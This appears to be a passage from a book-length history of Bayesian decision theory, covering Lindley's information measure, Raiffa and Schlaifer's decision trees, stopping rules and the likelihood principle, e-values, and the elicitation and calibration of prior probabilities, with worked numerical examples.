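Dennis Lindley, a British statistician who accepted prior probabilities, proposed a way to value experiments without mentioning acts at all. His 1956 paper, *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, is about experiments whose purpose is to gain knowledge about the world. Lindley borrowed a measure of uncertainty from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. The entropy of a set of probabilities is

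H = −(sum over θ of P(θ) × log₂ P(θ))

Entropy is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. An experiment's value is the average reduction in entropy from the prior to the posterior.

The launch firm's prior probability of strong demand is 0.4, which has an entropy of 0.971 bits. A favourable test result raises this probability to 0.64, with an entropy of 0.943, and an unfavourable one lowers it to 0.16, with an entropy of 0.634. The two results are equally likely, so the average entropy after the test is 0.788, and the test provides about 0.18 bits of information. The table compares this test with the one from the discussion of Blackwell, which is never favourable when demand is weak, and with a much poorer one. The last column gives the expected value of sample information.

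| Test | Favourable if strong | Favourable if weak | Information in bits | EVSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.18 | 13 |
| Never favourable if weak | 0.5 | 0 | 0.32 | 10 |
| Poor | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.007 | 0 |

The poor test provides some information but is worth nothing to the firm, which would launch whatever the result. Even after an unfavourable result, the probability of strong demand is 0.35 and launching is still worth about 2. The other two rows are a more serious problem for choosing a test by bits, because the test that provides more information is worth less to this firm.

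The two measures can differ much more than this. In the process example, a trial of 16 batches halves the variance of the firm's opinion, a gain of exactly half a bit of information, whether the prior mean is 2 or 20. But the trial is worth 1.93 in the first case and only about 0.005 in the second, where the firm is already almost certain to switch.

The Spanish statistician José Bernardo showed in 1979, in *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, that Lindley's measure is the solution to a four-step problem. The scientist chooses an experiment, sees the outcome and then, as the terminal act, reports a probability for each state. When the true state becomes known, the scientist receives a score equal to the logarithm of the probability reported for that state.

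Under this score, a scientist whose probability for strong demand is p, and who reports q, expects a score of p log₂ q + (1 − p) log₂(1 − q), which is largest when the report is honest (q = p). At p = 0.64, the expected score is −0.94 for an honest report and −1.29 for an exaggerated report of 0.9. Since an honest reporter's expected score is minus the entropy, the expected improvement in score from an experiment equals Lindley's information. Other scores also reward honesty, but Bernardo added the condition that the score should depend only on the probability given to the true state. With three or more states, the logarithm is then essentially the only choice.

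Bernardo's result removes the formal objection that science has no terminal acts, since publishing a distribution can be one. Fisher could still reply that a score for reports doesn't measure their consequences. The condition Bernardo added is also questionable. If demand turns out to be strong, a report that gave 0.2 to "strong" and 0.8 to "moderate" scores the same as one that gave 0.2 to "strong" and 0.8 to "weak", although the first was much closer to the truth. A laboratory with a fixed budget can use bits to choose between experiments of equal cost, but to decide how much to spend, it has to decide how much a bit is worth.

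Most current work on Bayesian experimental design uses Lindley's measure, under the name expected information gain. The measure is hard to compute in complicated models because it requires the overall probability of each possible outcome, which is an average over all the states. *Step-DAD* (Marcel Hedman and colleagues, 2025) trains a neural network before the experiment to choose each measurement based on earlier results, then retrains it as the data arrive. The network is trained to gain as much information as possible over the whole experiment, whereas ACTION-BED trains its networks for a particular final act. Fisher's reason for preferring information applies to a laboratory whose data will serve unknown users, but not to a firm with one product to launch.

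### Oil wells and business cases

Raiffa and Schlaifer soon found the four-move problem too narrow themselves, for reasons unrelated to pure science. One of Raiffa's students at the Business School, Jack Grayson, was writing a thesis on how oil wildcatters make decisions, and Raiffa encouraged him to consider how they ought to make them. Raiffa told Fienberg this was in the academic year 1961–62, but his memoir dates Grayson's study to 1960, so his doubts may have begun before the 1961 book appeared.

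The book has its own oil wildcatter, who can pay for seismic readings and must then drill or sell. Raiffa and Schlaifer acknowledged that a real wildcatter could also sell part of the rights or share the risk with others, that geological information from one venture might be crucial to the next, and that money spent on one well might rule out another. They assumed that the wildcatter could account for all of this in the utilities at the ends of the tree. Grayson's subject included much of what they had left to those utilities, since wildcatters had to decide how to gather evidence from surveys, soundings, wells and experts, and how to form syndicates to share risks.

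The exploratory well was the awkward case, because drilling one is both a terminal act and a way of gathering information. Suppose a prospector owns two neighbouring sites, a well costs 40, and oil is worth 100. Both sites have oil with probability 0.25, only the first with probability 0.05, only the second with probability 0.05, and neither with probability 0.65. Each site has oil with probability 0.3, so a single well loses 10 on average. If the first well finds oil, the probability at the second site rises to 0.83, and drilling there is worth 43. If the first well is dry, the prospector stops. The chance of a profitable second well is worth 0.3 × 43 = 13, so the whole plan gains 3. The first well is worth drilling only because it is both act and experiment, since it would lose 10 as a terminal act alone and cost 40 for information worth 13 as an experiment alone.

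With some ingenuity, this case still fits into four moves. The first well is the experiment, which costs 40 if it is dry and earns 60 if it finds oil. The utility function allows this because it includes the outcome z. But if there are ten sites, each well provides evidence about the next, and the prospector has to choose again after every one. The 1961 book mentions analysing experiments in stages like this, but covers only those that are easier to evaluate as a whole.

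Raiffa himself came to find the statistical form "too restrictive, too hobbling, too narrow", as he told Fienberg. Harvard's business students prepared two or three cases a day, most of them real decisions, and he recalls feeling that he had the wrong tools for them. A typical decision involved several uncertainties at once, on which production managers, marketing specialists or financial experts had opinions, and often no sample could be drawn.

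Formally, these decisions still fit the canonical form. A manager with nothing to sample chooses the null experiment, so only the last two moves of the tree remain, and the state can include as many uncertain quantities as the manager likes. Raiffa objected to the effort of forcing problems into this form when the parts of it that statisticians had worked hardest on were of no use.

The change of mind left a textbook unfinished. Raiffa, Schlaifer and their colleague John Pratt had written a more accessible successor to the 1961 book, with hundreds of exercises. McGraw-Hill distributed a preliminary edition of about a thousand pages in 1965, in a blue cardboard binder, and people called it the "blue monster". Raiffa and Schlaifer then lost interest in it. Schlaifer thought it was holding back progress and wanted nothing more to do with it. It came out in 1995 as *Introduction to Statistical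 Decision Theory*, after Raiffa had retired and Schlaifer had died. Pratt, who had stayed interested, did most of the polishing.

Schlaifer designed a case-based course in managerial economics for all 800 students entering the business school each year. At the end of one semester, some of them burned one of his books. Raiffa moved on to problems in public policy and medicine and began to call himself a decision analyst, a name Ronald Howard at Stanford had adopted independently. Raiffa worked with William Schwartz, a physician who took a hand calculator on his hospital rounds and came close to drawing decision trees for his students at the bedside. Raiffa would have preferred specialists to work out the trees in advance and publish them in reference books.

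Decision analysis kept most of the 1961 book. Its practitioners still assign subjective probabilities and utilities, average out and fold back, but they dropped the fixed sequence of four moves and the assumption that the evidence is a sample from a population. Folding back never depended on either, since it works on a finite tree of any length, so Raiffa and Schlaifer could abandon the form without giving up the argument for it.

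### Satisficing and cutting the tree

Raiffa and Schlaifer also demanded less of the decision maker in their 1961 book than its formulas suggest. Herbert Simon, an American social scientist, had argued in the 1950s that people settle for an act that is good enough instead of looking for the best one, which he called satisficing. Raiffa and Schlaifer said they completely agreed. They gladly used the word for their own intuitive selection of options, and admitted that in many situations this selection would quite properly leave only one option and nothing to calculate. They wanted formal analysis only for the parts of a problem where the decision maker believed it would be worthwhile.

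They took the same attitude to the length of the tree, and accepted that everyone must "cut the tree somewhere". This is sensible advice, but a cut in the wrong place can reverse the answer. The launch firm's payoff of 100 for strong demand might summarise two possibilities that the firm considers equally likely, 130 if no rival copies the product and 70 if one does. Now suppose that a market test in the shops would always bring the product to a rival's attention. Launching without the test is still worth 10. After a favourable test, launching is worth only 0.64 × 70 − 0.36 × 50 = 26.8, so the testing plan is worth 0.5 × 26.8 − 5 = 8.4 instead of 18, and the firm should launch at once. Raiffa and Schlaifer's utility function can express this, because it allows the payoff to depend on the experiment, but the firm must first think of the rival.

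### Small worlds and trees that grow

Savage had considered the problem in *The Foundations of Statistics*. He contrasted the proverb "look before you leap", which his theory follows, with "you can cross that bridge when you come to it". Taken literally, the theory requires people to choose a single plan for the rest of their lives, covering everything that might happen. Savage called this ridiculous and observed that nobody could plan even a picnic or a game of chess that way. In practice, people isolate a small part of the problem, which he called a small world, and apply the theory to it.

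In a small world, a consequence such as "the launch succeeds" stands for a whole range of possible futures. Savage asked when a person's choices in the small world would agree with those they would make in the full one. The launch firm's two answers, 18 and 8.4, differ because the value of success depends on something that the test affects and the small world omits. Savage could state conditions for agreement, but checking them requires knowing the larger world that the small one was meant to replace. He admitted that he had not resolved this difficulty, and hoped that people could use judgement and experience to choose small worlds well.

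In *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, the economist Peter Hammond (2026) considers a worse case, in which the decision maker could not describe the larger world even in principle. He takes an example from Homer. Some sailors can either pass close to the Sirens' island and get home early or avoid it and get home late. On a tree with only these options, passing close is best, but sailors who did so died because the singing made them stay. On a tree that includes this danger, the detour is best. The sorceress Kirke then tells Odysseus that he can make the short route safe by stopping his crew's ears with wax, and that if the crew tie him to the mast he can hear the singing and still get home. Each tree is a correct analysis of the options it contains, and each addition changes the best plan.

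When Odysseus learns, his list of possible states gets longer, which Hammond calls enlivening the tree. Bayes' theorem cannot lengthen the list, since it only redistributes probability among possibilities that already have some. Other economists have modelled unforeseen events with a list large enough to hold everything conceivable. Hammond avoids such a list because the agent who needs it cannot write it down.

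Hammond's alternative is for the agent to draw a tree of manageable size and, at each place where it has been cut, estimate the value a full analysis of the missing part would have given. The agent then works backwards as usual and takes the first step. Before the next decision, the agent discards the branches that are no longer possible, uses the effort saved to add detail to the rest, and solves the new tree. Chess players do something similar when they look a few moves ahead, judge the resulting positions and look again after the opponent has replied. Hammond thinks satisficing belongs in the choice of how much to model, and that the agent should then choose the best act in the model.

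The numbers at the cuts can also stand for opportunities that nobody can yet describe. Suppose the launch firm thinks that something better may turn up if it keeps its money, and values this prospect at 12. Staying out is now worth 12 instead of 0 and beats launching at once, which is worth 10. The market test also becomes more attractive, because the firm keeps its money after an unfavourable result. The plan is now worth 0.5 × 46 + 0.5 × 12 − 5 = 24. Hammond suggests that such evaluations may help justify the precautionary principle, the idea that people should be reluctant to take steps with poorly understood consequences.

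Raiffa and Schlaifer give advice about cutting the tree, and Hammond adds a reason to expect the judgement at the cut to change and a routine for revising it. Neither account gives the firm a way to check the value of 12, on which the recommendation depends. A firm that could not run the test should launch if the value is below 10 and wait if it is above 10.

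## Whether data that were not observed should matter

Someone who folds back a decision tree chooses an act by looking only at the branch that chance has taken. Classical statisticians also consider outcomes that could have occurred but did not. Raiffa gave Fienberg an example in which considering those outcomes changes the answer.

Each trial in a series succeeds with unknown probability p. An experimenter reports nine failures and then one success. He may have planned to run exactly ten trials or to continue until the first success. The probability of this sequence is p(1 − p)⁹ under both plans, so the likelihood is the same. If a decision maker starts with a uniform prior, conjugate updating gives the beta distribution with r″ = 2 and n″ = 12, usually written Beta(2, 10). Its mean is 1/6 under either plan.

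A classical statistician who tests whether p is 1/2, against the possibility that it is lower, calculates a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if p really is 1/2. Under the fixed plan, such a result is one success or none in ten trials. This happens in 11 of the 1,024 equally likely sequences, so the p-value is 0.011. Under the first-success plan, such a result is a first success that takes ten or more trials. This happens only if the first nine trials fail, so the p-value is 1/512, or 0.002.

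Both figures are below the customary .05, but Raiffa and Schlaifer gave an example in which significance depends on the plan. If the third and the last of ten trials succeed, the p-value is .0547 if the experimenter fixed the number of trials and .0195 if he fixed the number of successes. The usual unbiased estimate of p (one that is right on average over repeated experiments) also changes, from 2/10 to 1/9. For Raiffa's data under the first-success plan, the unbiased estimate is 0, although the experimenter has seen a success.

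### When the reason for stopping carries information

The probability of a complete result is the probability of the observations multiplied by the probability of stopping where the experimenter did, given those observations. Under both of Raiffa's plans the second factor is 1, because anyone following either plan would certainly have stopped after these ten trials. Hill (1989), in *A Theory of Bayesian Data Analysis*, concludes that the plan cannot add information about p, because stopping was logically certain given the data. This shows that the plan does not affect the likelihood, but not that only the likelihood matters, which a classical statistician denies.

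Raiffa and Schlaifer called stopping noninformative when two conditions hold. Given the observations, the probability of stopping must not depend on the state that matters to the decision. If it depends on another unknown quantity, the decision maker's prior must treat that quantity as independent of the state. An experimenter who tosses a coin before each trial and stops at the first tail meets both conditions, even if the coin's bias is unknown, provided that the prior treats the bias as independent of p.

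Stopping is informative when someone who knows the state decides when to stop. In one of Raiffa and Schlaifer's examples, the operator of a process knows p, the probability of success, and generates 10 trials if p is at most 1/2 and 20 if it is higher. Suppose the process stops after 10 trials with 5 successes. With a uniform prior, the successes and failures alone would give a posterior mean of 0.5 for p. But stopping at 10 shows that p is at most 1/2, which lowers the mean to 0.39.

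Stopping can also be informative indirectly. An inspector may sample items until he has found a set number with one kind of defect, although only another kind matters to the decision. If the decision maker believes the two defect rates tend to rise together, the sample size is evidence about the rate that matters.

### Before the data, the plan matters to everybody

The plan still matters when the experimenter is choosing it. Raiffa and Schlaifer warned readers to keep this choice separate from the analysis of the data, and Hill makes the same distinction. At move 1, different stopping rules are different experiments, with different costs and different chances of each outcome. For someone with a uniform prior, the expected number of trials under the first-success plan is infinite, because the wait would be so long if p were very small, whereas a plan of ten trials has a known cost.

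Suppose the launch firm can repeat the market test that is favourable half the time when demand is strong and never when it is weak. Each run costs 5, and the runs are independent once demand is given. If the firm orders three runs together, it has a probability of 0.4 × 0.875 = 0.35 of at least one favourable result, after which it launches and earns 100. The plan is worth 35 − 15 = 20. If the firm buys one run at a time and stops at the first favourable result, or after three runs, the chance of launching is the same but the firm pays for 2.5 runs on average, so the plan is worth 22.5. Three unfavourable results would lower the probability of strong demand to 0.08 under either plan, so the firm would make the same choice.

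### The likelihood principle and Birnbaum's argument

The likelihood principle, which generalises Raiffa's example, holds that two results provide the same evidence about the state if the likelihood of one is the same multiple of the likelihood of the other in every state. For example, the likelihood of "one success in ten trials", reported without the order, is 10p(1 − p)⁹, and the 10 cancels out of Bayes' theorem. Anyone who applies the theorem with a prior that does not depend on the plan therefore obeys the principle, but p-values violate it.

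In 1962 the American statistician Allan Birnbaum argued that people without priors should accept the likelihood principle too, because it follows from two others that many of them already hold. *A note on recent criticisms to Birnbaum's theorem* (Peña and Berger, 2017) sets out both. The conditionality principle is that when a coin toss decides which of two experiments to run, the evidence is the same as if the experimenter had simply run the chosen one. The sufficiency principle is that two results of the same experiment provide the same evidence if they agree on a sufficient statistic.

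Suppose we flip a fair coin to choose between Raiffa's plans, using the fixed plan for heads and the first-success plan for tails. By conditionality, heads followed by nine failures and a success provides the same evidence as those data from the fixed plan alone. Likewise, tails followed by those data provides the same evidence as those data from the first-success plan alone. In the combined experiment, both results have probability ½p(1 − p)⁹, so a sufficient statistic can have the same value for both, and by sufficiency they provide the same evidence. The data therefore provide the same evidence under either plan.

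The philosopher Deborah Mayo, in *On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle* (2013), objects that the argument combines two different ways of drawing an inference. A classical statistician can satisfy sufficiency by calculating a p-value for the whole experiment, including the coin toss. This p-value is the average of 0.011 and 0.002, about 0.006, whichever way the coin lands. But a statistician who accepts conditionality reports the p-value for the plan actually used, so the two steps of Birnbaum's argument concern different p-values. Peña and Berger reply that Birnbaum applied both principles to the final inference, whereas Mayo's sufficiency principle is about the output of a method. *Discussion of "On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle"* (2014) also defends the proof, but argues that Mayo changed the conditionality principle. Mayo's distinction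 is a coherent way to avoid Birnbaum's conclusion, but it changes his premises, so it does not refute his proof.

Evans (2013), in *What does the proof of Birnbaum's theorem prove?*, makes a different objection. He thinks that Birnbaum left out a hypothesis, that adding it makes sufficiency unnecessary, and that the result is "almost vacuous". He criticizes a stronger conditionality principle, which allows conditioning on any part of the result whose probabilities do not depend on the state. Sometimes there are two such parts. In his example, the observed result is twice as probable in state 1 as in state 2, whichever part the statistician conditions on. But if the state is 1, picking the state that makes the result more probable is right half the time conditional on one part and a third of the time conditional on the other. A statistician who cares about error rates has no reason to treat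 the two analyses as equivalent. Peña and Berger accept that this is a difficulty for classical statisticians, but answer that Birnbaum's proof needs only sufficiency and the coin-toss version of the conditionality principle.

Lincovil Curivil and Patriota (2026), in *Birnbaum's principles in Venn diagrams*, have since proved the theorem for finite experiments in the proof-checking language Lean. They confirm that strong conditionality is enough, because a chain of four conditionality steps connects any two results with proportional likelihoods. For them, the remaining question is whether evidence stays equal along the whole chain. Raiffa and Schlaifer did not need to answer it, because their argument relies on the prior.

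### Sampling until the result looks good

The best reason to care about the stopping rule is that researchers can exploit it. A researcher who tests a true hypothesis at the 5 per cent level after each of five equal batches of data, and stops as soon as the result is significant, will reject the hypothesis about 14 per cent of the time. The rate is about 19 per cent with ten batches, and it approaches 100 per cent as the number of batches grows. Anyone who reads the final result as though the sample size had been fixed will badly underestimate how often such results occur by chance.

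Savage and a group of mostly British statisticians argued about this in a discussion published in 1962 as *The Foundations of Statistical Inference*. Peter Armitage, a medical statistician, accepted that posterior probabilities do not depend on the stopping rule, and counted this against them. If a man stops an investigation when the data have moved far enough from his hypothesis, Armitage said, "Thou shalt be misled if thou dost not know that". He also suspected that Bayesians had the same problem. With a flat prior, an average two standard errors from zero puts zero far out in the tail of the posterior distribution, and anyone who keeps sampling will eventually reach two standard errors.

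To get this protection, classical statisticians have to know what the experimenter would have done in circumstances that never arose. Savage argued that the stopping rule is irrelevant, but when he first heard the idea from the British statistician George Barnard in 1952, he thought it scandalous that anyone could hold "an idea so patently wrong". Barnard's reason was that nobody judging an experiment can see the experimenter's intention.

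*E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) gives an example in which a p-value depends on data that were not observed. A trial with 50 patients has a p-value of 0.1. The researchers' boss hears only that the result is promising and orders 30 more patients, then learns the p-value and cancels the order. The data are unchanged, but 0.1 is no longer a valid p-value, because the boss would have extended the trial after some other results.

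They also retell a story by John Pratt, later Raiffa and Schlaifer's co-author. A statistician analyses some voltages measured by an engineer, then notices that her meter reads only up to 10. Although no reading reached 10, he needs a new analysis because higher readings would have been cut off. She reassures him that she would have used a second meter for those. The next day she finds that the second meter was broken, so he needs the new analysis after all.

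### Savage's bound

Savage answered Armitage with a limit on how often a sampler can mislead anyone. Suppose a sampler continues until the data are at least ten times as probable under a false hypothesis as under the true one. The probabilities of all the sequences of observations at which he would stop add up to at most 1 under the false hypothesis, so they add up to at most 1/10 under the true one. His chance of success is therefore at most 1/10, however long he continues, and for a ratio of k to one it is at most 1/k.

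In Savage's example, an urn holds either three red balls and one black or three black and one red. An experimenter who wants to show that most are red draws one ball at a time, replacing each. Each red ball multiplies the likelihood ratio by 3 and each black one divides it by 3, so he needs to draw three more reds than blacks for the ratio to pass 10. If most of the balls are in fact black, his chance of ever getting that lead is only 1/27.

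The same reasoning covers a hypothesis with many possible values, provided that the observer's prior is proper, meaning that it is a genuine probability distribution. A flat prior over all numbers is improper because its total is infinite, and Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld later studied how such priors allow reasoning to a foregone conclusion. A proper prior takes account of the sample size, which Armitage's threshold of two standard errors does not. For example, in a test of whether an average is exactly 0, the alternative might give the average a prior centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. If each observation also has a standard deviation of 1, a sample average two standard errors from 0 favours the alternative by 1.9 to 1 after 10 observations, but favours 0 by 1.4 to 1 after 100 and by about 13.5 to 1 after 10,000.

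The bound's main weakness is that it is an average over the observer's prior. If the true mean is only slightly below 0, a determined sampler is almost sure to convince the observer eventually that it is above 0. Savage admitted this and answered that the observer had been very confident at the outset that the mean was not so close to 0, which is a good answer only if the observer really was that confident. The bound also assumes that the sampler reports every observation, because hiding the unfavourable ones changes the data and not just the stopping rule.

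David Cox objected that the Bayesian test doesn't address the question he wanted to ask, which was whether the data were consistent with 0. A small real effect, such as 0.02 in the sample of 10,000, counts in favour of 0 only because the prior made any other value so close to 0 very unlikely. Savage conceded that such a prior might be wrong for many problems, but he didn't think that justified a procedure that conflicts with every prior.

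By then Barnard had retreated to a middle position. He still thought the stopping rule was irrelevant when choosing between specified hypotheses, but he thought it mattered when there was a single hypothesis and no specified alternative. If someone testing for extrasensory perception intended to continue until the result was significant at one in ten thousand, Barnard would look at how long it took. Savage replied that the alternative in this case was clear enough, namely a score slightly above chance.

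### Priors that depend on the plan

Savage's argument applies less well to the many Bayesian analyses whose prior comes from a general rule and does not represent anyone's beliefs. The statistician Harold Jeffreys devised a widely used rule that derives the prior from the sampling distribution. For Raiffa's fixed plan, it gives a beta prior with r′ = 1/2 and n′ = 1, and a posterior mean of 0.136. For the first-success plan, it gives a prior proportional to 1/(p√(1 − p)) and a posterior mean of 0.095. A statistician who follows Jeffreys' rule therefore needs to know the experimenter's intentions, as a classical statistician does.

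De Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians*, examined a simulation by the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder, who had concluded that stopping rules were no problem for Bayesians. Rouder generated 20,000 data sets in which the average was 0 and 20,000 in which he drew the average from the prior. In each, he sampled until the odds reached 10 to 1 for either hypothesis or he had 25 observations. Among data sets with the same final odds, such as 3.5 to 1, the ratio of data sets generated under the two hypotheses matched those odds, so the odds were accurate.

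De Heide and Grünwald reproduced this kind of result but pointed out that it depends heavily on drawing the average afresh from the prior each time. Researchers who use a prior for convenience often want to know what would happen if the true value were fixed somewhere in the range the prior covers. For most default priors, the stated odds can then fail to match the actual odds when researchers choose when to stop. Rouder's check is impossible for priors with an infinite total, such as Jeffreys' prior for the first-success plan, because nobody can draw a value from them. De Heide and Grünwald conclude that only someone whose prior represents their beliefs at least fairly well can fully ignore the stopping rule. Raiffa and Schlaifer's decision maker is supposed to have such a prior.

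### Tests that stay valid whenever sampling stops

Since about 2020, statisticians have developed tests, based on e-values, that let researchers stop collecting data whenever they like and still limit the error rate. An e-value for a hypothesis is a number calculated from the data that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. Chugg and colleagues explain it as a gambler's fund. The gambler starts with 1 dollar and repeatedly stakes the whole fund at odds that would be fair, or worse than fair, if the hypothesis were true. A large fund is evidence against the hypothesis.

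To test whether p = 1/2, the gambler chooses some other value q before the first trial and bets as though p were q. Each failure multiplies the fund by (1 − q)/0.5 and each success by q/0.5.

| Value of q | Fund after nine failures | Fund after the final success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 198 | 39.7 |
| 0.2 | 69 | 27.5 |
| 0.4 | 5.2 | 4.1 |

These figures do not depend on the experimenter's plan. If p is 1/2, the probability that the fund ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20, however long the game lasts. This follows from an inequality that Jean Ville proved in 1939, which for a fund like this one gives the same limit as Savage's. With q = 0.2 the fund passes 20 at the seventh failure, so an experimenter who checked after every trial could have stopped there and rejected p = 1/2 at the 5 per cent level.

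The method also derives from Wald's wartime work. According to *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026), a test that multiplies likelihood ratios in this way is Wald's sequential test without the lower limit at which the experimenter accepts the hypothesis.

E-values improve on Savage's bound when the hypothesis under test covers many states. An e-value must average at most 1 in each of those states, so the limit on errors holds in each state and not just on average over a prior. Bayes factors (ratios of the average likelihoods under two hypotheses) meet this requirement when the hypothesis under test has only one possible value, but most do not when it has several. For Raiffa's data, a uniform prior on the alternatives to p = 1/2 gives a Bayes factor of 9.3, which is therefore also a valid e-value.

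*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of a decade of reforms in statistical practice, notes that the freedom to stop reduces power, the probability of detecting a real effect. Dividing 1 by an e-value gives a p-value. With q = 0.2, the final fund of 27.5 gives 0.036, compared with 0.011 for the ordinary test under the fixed plan. The experimenter can instead divide 1 by the highest value the fund has reached, which gives 0.015. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) sets out this rule for particle physicists.

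An e-value also depends on the analyst. The gambler must choose q, or a set of weights on different values of q, without seeing the data, and those weights act much like a prior. All three rows of the table are legitimate, and their evidence against p = 1/2 ranges from strong to weak. Chugg and colleagues accept this as a limitation, though they point out that p-values and Bayes factors also involve choices.

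## Where the prior probabilities come from

Analysts who use e-values instead of priors still need judgement, because they have to choose their weights before they see the data. Raiffa told Fienberg that his colleagues at Columbia, who wanted to keep judgement out of science, called it "squishy judgmental, psychological stuff". They had a serious concern, which was that two scientists with the same data could reach different answers because their opinions differed.

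Savage replied that shifting sands are a better foundation than a void, and Raiffa explains that the void means making no use of judgement. The launch firm can refuse to state a probability for strong demand, but it still has to launch or not launch, and it would be deciding without using what its sales managers know. The reply is convincing only if their judgement is better than nothing, and the way to find out is to compare people's probabilities with what happens.

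The sampling distribution, which the Columbia statisticians accepted, also depends on judgement. The launch firm's figures of 0.8 and 0.3 assume that this market test will behave as earlier tests did, though the product may be unlike the earlier ones. If a favourable result had probability 0.6 when demand is weak, instead of 0.3, the testing plan would be worth 9 and the firm should launch without the test. The two kinds of judgement still differ in degree, because a firm that runs many market tests can check its figures for them, but it launches this product only once.

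### Records, bets and imagined samples

Raiffa and Schlaifer thought a prior was easiest to choose when there was a long record. If a factory has figures for hundreds of past lots, and its production process is stable, most reasonable people will accept a prior that matches the record. Someone still has to judge whether a conjugate distribution fits the record closely enough. In Raiffa and Schlaifer's experience, the method of fitting almost never affected the decision.

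When there is no past record, the prior expresses the odds at which the decision maker is willing to bet. Few people can describe a whole distribution, so the statistician asks for two or three figures, finds a conjugate distribution that fits them, and works out what else it implies. The decision maker then accepts or rejects those implications. It helps to ask about familiar quantities, because many people who would bet on a standard deviation have no opinion about the reciprocal of a variance.

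In one of the book's examples, a man bets on the Democrats' share of the vote at the next election. He gives a probability of 3/4 that it will be above 50 per cent and 1/2 that it will be above 53 per cent. A beta distribution with r′ = 62.9 and n′ = 118.5 fits both statements. In a poll of 100 voters, 45 are Democrats, and conjugate updating gives r″ = 107.9 and n″ = 218.5. Raiffa and Schlaifer say the odds are now 6 to 4 in favour of the Democrats. This must be a slip, because the posterior mean is 0.494 and the odds are about 4 to 3 against them.

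The bettor may dislike this answer. He may think that so small a poll should hardly have moved him, or that a count of real voters should have moved him much further. Either way, he has given his earlier evidence two different weights and has to decide which he believes. Raiffa and Schlaifer therefore recommend testing a prior on an imagined sample before collecting a real one. Suppose the bettor would offer 3 to 1 on the Democrats today and 3 to 1 against them after such a poll. The prior that fits both odds has r′ = 9.4 and n′ = 16, so his political analysis counts for as much as a poll of 16 voters rather than 118.

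Some critics said that choosing a prior by looking at its posterior violates the logic of Bayes' theorem. Raiffa and Schlaifer answered that these critics took the words "prior" and "posterior" too literally, since the decision maker's task is to find one consistent set of probabilities for all the states and outcomes. They went further and called it "irresponsible" to keep a prior if the posterior after a real sample conflicts with one's best judgement. That is harder to defend, because a manager determined to launch could decide after every unfavourable test that the prior had been too low. Testing the prior against an imagined sample is much safer, because the manager does not yet know which result he or she will want to explain away.

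### How good people's probabilities are

Many people doubt that a unique event, such as one country's leaving the eurozone, has a probability. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) trace such doubts to John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes. Ramsey's choice between gambles still yields a number for such an event, but one outcome cannot show whether the number was a good one. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, gives the example of a general who puts the chance of winning a battle at 70 per cent and loses. The general may have judged badly or been unlucky. The usual solution is to look at many judgements together. Generals are well calibrated if they win about 70 per cent of the battles to which they give that chance.

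Raiffa and his students began collecting such judgements around 1960, many of them from design engineers and marketing specialists at DuPont and Ford. The experts were willing to give probabilities, contrary to sceptics' predictions, but the quality of their answers was a problem. The team asked each expert for an interquartile range for an unknown quantity, with a quarter of the probability below the range and a quarter above it. Half of the true values should fall inside such ranges, but Raiffa recalls that only about a third did. Experts also answered questions about money differently when the questions described gains and losses than when they described total assets. The team learned to ask both ways and show the experts their contradictions, so that they would think harder.

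In *A progress report on the training of probability assessors* (2013), a study from 1969, Alpert and Raiffa asked how well untrained people assess probabilities and whether they can learn to do it better. In MIT OpenCourseWare's classroom version, *Alpert-Raiffa Experiment* (2011), students are told that the median salary of a Boston Red Sox player in 1998 was a million dollars, then give the lower and upper quartiles of their opinion about the 2008 figure. *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, quotes the 1969 study's main result: twice as many true values fell outside people's 50% ranges as inside. Alpert and Raiffa thought that telling people to widen their ranges was not enough, because the errors varied so much between people and questions.

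Other researchers found the same thing. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) reviewed the experiments to that date. When people gave ranges that should have missed 2 per cent of true values, the ranges missed between 20 and 50 per cent. Weather forecasters did much better, perhaps because they had been giving probabilities every day for years. A few studies found that practice helped other people somewhat too.

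Some of the overconfidence may come from the choice of questions in the experiments. Lichtenstein and her co-authors warn that an experimenter who uses only a few questions may pick deceptive ones, such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia. Nobody can be well calibrated on a test full of such questions. But Raiffa's engineers were judging real quantities in their own work, and their ranges were also too narrow.

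An overconfident expert can still be useful. The Brier score, a rule for grading forecasts that dates from 1950, shows how. It averages the squared gap between each stated probability and the result, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose an expert gives five products a 0.8 chance of strong demand and five others a 0.2 chance, and that three of the first group and one of the second sell strongly. The meteorologist Allan Murphy later showed that the Brier score can be split into three parts:

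score = uncertainty + miscalibration − resolution

Four products in ten sell strongly, so the uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The miscalibration is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the actual frequency in each group. It is 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02, because the stated probability is wrong only for the first group. The resolution is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency of 0.4, which is 0.2² = 0.04. The expert therefore scores 0.24 + 0.02 − 0.04 = 0.22. Someone who said 0.4 for every product would be perfectly calibrated but have a worse score of 0.24. This case supports Savage's remark about sand, though an expert who could not tell the products apart would add only error.

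The blog post suggests that people write down the range that comes naturally and then widen it by about half. In a normal distribution, an interval that contains a third of true values extends about 0.43 standard deviations either side of the centre, and one that contains half extends 0.67. The author tried this on the career passing yardage of the American footballer Tom Brady, widening a range of 20,000 to 100,000 yards to about 13,000 to 150,000. The true figure, 89,214, was already inside the first range, but a single case shows little, as with the general.

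This correction matters most when the prior seems to make a trial unnecessary. Suppose the firm that can switch to a new process has a prior for the gain with mean 20 and standard deviation 10. Perfect information is then worth only 0.085, and at a price of 0.01 a batch no trial is worth running, so the firm should switch without one. If the firm has been as overconfident as Raiffa's experts, the standard deviation should be about 15, and perfect information is worth 0.64. A trial of 14 batches would then produce a net gain of about 0.12.

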